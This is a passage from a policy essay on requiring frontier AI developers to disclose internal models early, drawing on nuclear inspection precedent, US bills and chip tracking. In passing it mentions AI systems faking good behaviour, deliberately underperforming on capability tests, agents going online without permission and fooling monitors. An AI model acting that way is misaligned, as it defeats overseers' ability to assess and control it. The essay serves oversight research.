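| Usage | How long do the models work without a person steering them? | How far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed | It exposes working methods and may look reckless |
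| Safety mitigations | Have staff tried to make the models fool their monitors? | Whether the safeguards work | Attackers could learn the weak points |
| Governance | How many employees have access, and how senior are they? | Whether a few people control the system | It may expose poor management |

The paper proposes starting with four questions, since companies will resist answering everything. The questions cover what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

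Only the question about the difference from public models would give much warning of a sudden disclosure. The paper calls for a broad answer, so a company could write that its internal model is "somewhat stronger at coding" whether the gap was two months or nine. The gap would be harder to obscure if the company reported scores on the same tests for its best internal and best public models. The paper suggests two tests of research and programming, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledges that the strongest models may soon score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative.

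The paper also suggests asking companies what share of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones. A sharp rise could be an early sign that a company is automating its research, and might reveal more than a test score. News of the rise might also frighten competitors into doing the same, so the paper suggests letting a company give such figures to a regulator in confidence.

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report for the laws in California, New York and the EU. They want companies to explain why an internal system is acceptably safe in terms of means, motive and opportunity:

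- **Means:** could the system do serious harm, and hide it?
- **Motive:** is it inclined to?
- **Opportunity:** would its permissions and the company's monitoring give it the chance?

The company would answer the same questions about its own employees, who might misuse a model or steal it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, and motive to matter most in the long run. Motive is hard to measure, though, because models sometimes fake good behaviour. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when the company keeps testing its controls.

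This format would have been useful before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was deliberately testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly have argued that they lacked the means. Its safety case would have depended largely on the models lacking the opportunity, but in late May its staff had already seen agents going online without permission. Whoever wrote the report would have had to explain why the isolation was still good enough. That might have alerted the company's leaders, even if no regulator had understood it.

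Delaney and colleagues also ask companies to present the best arguments against their conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. The explanations would help with the problem Dye described. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a company left out a test because it was irrelevant or because the result was embarrassing.

### When the duty should start

The earliest practical trigger for notice is a plan to train a large model, and the revoked American order used this trigger. An authority would then know the size and likely date of the training run before the model existed, but not what the model could do.

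The authority would learn more from a trigger based on a capability score, but the company might delay the test, or the model might deliberately do badly on it. A rule could require tests at fixed points during training, which would at least stop a company from delaying them until launch.

First internal use is easier to define, because someone decides to give staff access, usually on a particular day. By then the company knows something about what the model can do, and the model is about to get access to the company's code and computers.

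The deadline for a report matters almost as much as the event that triggers it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes a report whenever internal use changes significantly and at least every 90 days, while Delaney and colleagues would allow 14 days after a change that undermines the company's previous case for safety. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the public announcement on 7 April. A 14-day deadline starting that day would have fallen before the announcement, and a 90-day deadline would have fallen after it.

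| Deadline | When a report on Mythos would have been due | Compared with the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The first day of internal use | 24 February | 42 days earlier |
| 14 days later | 10 March | 28 days earlier |
| 90 days later | 25 May | 48 days later |

A fixed 90-day deadline alone would have been useless as a warning. Early notice would therefore depend mostly on the earlier trigger for significant changes, and the company decides which changes are significant. Delaney and colleagues make that decision less arbitrary by asking whether the last safety argument still holds. Because many small changes can add up, they also keep a quarterly report as a backstop.

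Their rule covers any internal system that is riskier than everything its developer has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes its goals harder to check. This suits a company with a good public model, since it needn't report every minor experiment. For a laboratory that has released nothing, almost any internal system would qualify. This would help catch a straight-shot company, but a law would need a minimum size or capability to exempt small projects such as a student's chatbot.

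### A nuclear rule about early notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has already had to make a reporting deadline earlier. Under the 1976 version of a rule called Code 3.1, a country normally had to tell the agency about a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) explains that this left inspectors too little time to prepare, so the agency changed the rule in the early 1990s. The modified version requires notice as soon as a country decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first, according to a statement by the agency's legal adviser (IAEA, 2009).

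Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the agency it was going back to the old rule. In September 2009 it reported another enrichment plant, near Qom. American officials said that Western intelligence had been watching the site for years.

Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified rule. Acton found this absurd, because parliament had not ratified the original rule either, and Iran had changed similar technical arrangements before without asking parliament. The IAEA held that a country can't change or suspend these arrangements by itself. On 30 September the agency's director general confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations, and in 2010 the UN Security Council told Iran to apply the modified rule.

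The dispute returned in February 2021, when Iran again stopped applying the rule. In a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran described the rule as one of several voluntary transparency measures. FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), from a think tank highly critical of the Iranian government, says the IAEA found in February 2024 that Iran had committed another violation by starting to build a power reactor near Darkovin without telling the agency in advance.

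The modified rule made a violation much easier to recognise, though it did not make Iran report on time. An undeclared half-built plant is itself evidence of a violation under the modified rule. An inspector who found one under the old rule couldn't accuse the country of anything, because the deadline for declaring it might still be years away.

If a company has to report an AI model only at release, an employee who reveals a secret model during training has not shown that the company broke any rule. If the company must report a model when it decides to train it or first uses it internally, the same revelation could justify an investigation.

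Legislators can also learn from Iran's argument about ratification. A developer will find it easier to dispute a duty that appears only in a voluntary code or a technical annex, so the trigger and deadline belong in the law itself.

A nuclear plant takes years to build, so notice at the decision to build gives inspectors years to prepare, but a company can plan and train an AI model within months, and 180 days could be longer than the whole project. It is also easier to identify the decision to build a plant, which has a site and a budget, than the decision to build a model that staff improve every day. A legislature would probably have to name specific events that trigger notice, such as starting a training run above a certain size or giving a model to the first employee outside the team that trained it.

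### Who should hear first

A confidential report to a regulator carries the smallest risk of leaks. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA bars the agency from passing what it learns to any country, organisation or person, except its governing board and the staff who need the information. The agency can publish summaries if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. Countries would tell inspectors much less if they expected their rivals to read it.

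A regulator that receives a confidential report may still do nothing about it. Officials may lack the expertise to understand the report, or they may want the model for their own intelligence services. Vetted outside researchers could supply the missing expertise by examining the evidence and the model. They would help less when officials want the model, unless they were free to speak publicly about a danger the government ignored.

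Both proposals for company reports would keep some material from the public. Delaney and colleagues would put the details of defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, since such an employee could use those details as a guide. They would also have companies consider whether a misbehaving AI might learn from a published report how its overseers watch it.

None of these dangers justifies keeping the model's existence from the public indefinitely. Under a sensible arrangement, the developer would give the regulator the full report within two weeks of first internal use, let vetted researchers examine the system soon afterwards, and publish a short statement of its existence and general abilities by a fixed date. The date could be 90 days away, as in Project Zero's policy on software flaws. The regulator could delay a particular detail for security reasons, but it should have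 to set a new date each time. A 90-day deadline would have come too late for Mythos, but it would matter for a model that its developer intended to keep secret for a year.

Reporting also takes time and money. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives no cost estimate but predicts that most of the cost will come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse tests that large developers already run for system cards. A small laboratory that publishes no system cards would have more to set up, though running a few tests should cost far less than training a frontier model.

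### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how well they would deal with a model that a company never releases.

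| Bill | Who evaluates models | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Possibly, depending on what the evaluations and reports cover |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with approval required before release | Perhaps through evaluation, but the approval rule applies only to release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, because testing comes before internal deployment |

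Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would include model cards, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, and would vary with the size of the developer. Trahan now leads a revised version that sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could learn about internal models through audits and incident reports, but only if the final text requires them to include that information.

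MONITOR would let a company build and use a model indefinitely without approval, provided it didn't release the model. That is a large gap for a bill meant to control the most powerful systems. The bill's sponsor, Adam Schiff, seems to understand the need to look inside companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he praised the idea of independent monitors within AI companies and wanted to make them compulsory. If the verification organisations worked that way, they would see unreleased models even though the approval rule didn't cover them.

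SAFE would give the earliest and most reliable notice of the three, because evaluators would already be on site and the company would need to have a model tested before staff could use it. There is a good precedent in the nuclear industry. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Evaluators at an AI company would need much rarer skills, though, and might be tempted to take a job at the company they were inspecting.

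SAFE could also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into development. To enforce a limit on growth, officials would need regular measurements of the developer's internal models. The developer could then hide a year of progress from them only by falsifying the measurements or concealing a second project.

The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Capability would grow about 23-fold in that time if it doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration. The emergency power is also of little use against a model that the secretary has never heard of. Congress could improve the bill by immediately requiring companies to file a brief notice of a model's first internal use, since they could do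 so long before the government had hired its evaluators.

The White House may act sooner. According to Hashim and colleagues, its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. How much earlier notice this gives depends on whether the auditors can see unreleased models and whom they may tell.

### Finding a developer that does not report

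All these rules work best for companies the government already knows about. A developer might ignore the law or honestly believe it doesn't apply. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a possible international ban on some AI research, and several would also help find a model that its developer should have reported.

Employees are probably the best source, because they can reveal what a model does and how the company uses it. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law and gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

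Rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as in the financial programme, would be small under California's AI law. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, so a whistleblower would get at most $300,000, which may be far less than the value of the company shares she would give up by leaving. The EU can fine even a laboratory with no revenue up to €15 million, so the same percentages would allow a reward of up to €4.5 million. A legislature that wants to copy the financial programme therefore has to raise the penalties too, or pay rewards from another fund.

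The number of people who know the secret also matters. Suppose each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64% with 50 people, but only 18% with ten. Real colleagues influence each other, and a company can choose its most loyal staff for a secret project. Whistleblowing is therefore weakest against the small closed groups that Kokotajlo worried about.

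Chip records can identify a developer even if nobody discloses its work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that tracking AI chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips at a known site and install cameras to check that none are removed.

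Another proposal is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a record of how its chips are used. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, it uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how the company used 6.5 million of them, 700,000 are left. That is about a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for training V3, so the company could not have trained a similar model in the remaining hours without a much more efficient method. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so this calculation becomes less reassuring every year.

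Chip records reveal even less about which model is using the chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding signs of critical hacking ability. OpenAI reports that, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so someone who watched only the total would have seen little change.

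Intelligence agencies can combine such records with intercepted messages, financial data and interviews. They can find more evidence of a project that needs thousands of chips, but Scher warns that much AI research needs few. Democracies also rightly place legal limits on spying on domestic companies, so a regulator with the power to demand documents is usually a better choice for monitoring a domestic laboratory.

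Inspectors may need access to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever done so. Accusing another government is politically damaging, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. A regulator might use a similar power over companies more readily if it also carried out routine inspections, because a visit would then not amount to an accusation.

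### Choosing between the designs

The ratings below assume that the authority can impose serious penalties. They are rough judgements because most of these designs have little or no track record with AI companies.

| Design | How early it gives notice | Reliance on the developer's honesty | Risk of leaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Whenever the company chooses | Very high | Low, as the company chooses the content | Low |
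| Notice of planned training | Before the model exists | High, but chip records can expose a large omission | Low | Low |
| Capability trigger | During or after training | High if the company runs the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report on first internal use | Often weeks or months before release | High unless someone checks | Moderate, rising with the number of readers | Moderate |
| Evaluators inside the company | Before internal use | Fairly low | High, because they see so much | High |
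| Approval before release | Shortly before release, if there is one | Moderate | Moderate | High, including delays |
| Whistleblower rewards | Unpredictable | Low, but someone must speak up | Moderate | Low |
| Chip and data-centre records | Before or during training | Fairly low for large projects | Low | Moderate |
| Intelligence gathering | Unpredictable | Very low | Low, but the public may never hear | High |

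Evaluators inside companies can find out what a model can do before staff start using it, and they don't have to rely much on the developer's honesty. But placing good evaluators in every laboratory would be very expensive. Requiring developers to give short notices of planned training and first internal use would be much cheaper and could cover far more of them. It makes sense to require these notices widely and send evaluators to the few companies whose notices, chips or former employees give cause for concern. Requiring approval before release may still prevent harm to the public, but it shouldn't be the main source of early warning.

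### A laboratory that stays silent

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example, which has no products and trained its model with 8×10²⁵ operations, tells nobody that the model is better than any public one.

A rule requiring approval before release would not affect the model. A duty to announce training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not cover it either, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would require notice before training began. The reporting rule proposed by Delaney and colleagues would cover the model from its first day of internal use, because the laboratory has released nothing to compare it with. However, the laboratory could ignore either duty if nobody knew the laboratory existed.

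The number of chips a laboratory used would probably reveal that it was training a model ahead of the public ones. To finish the training in about three months, it would need roughly 25,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, such as Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their maximum. The companies that sold or rented out the chips would have a record of the customer. If they had to report such customers to the regulator, the regulator could ask the laboratory whether it had such a model.

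The laboratory could tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie. If it refused, the regulator could tell it apart from the many companies that have nothing to report, and could send evaluators. A lie would be riskier than the original silence, because any employee who knew about the model could prove that the laboratory had deceived the government. If penalties were high and a whistleblower received a share of them, the laboratory's leaders would have to trust every one of those employees not to report the lie.

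This would work less well if the laboratory had found a method that needed only a few hundred chips. The laboratory would not stand out among thousands of ordinary customers, and the regulator would depend on an employee coming forward. It might also answer honestly and be wrong, because its staff had not tested the model well enough to know what it could do.
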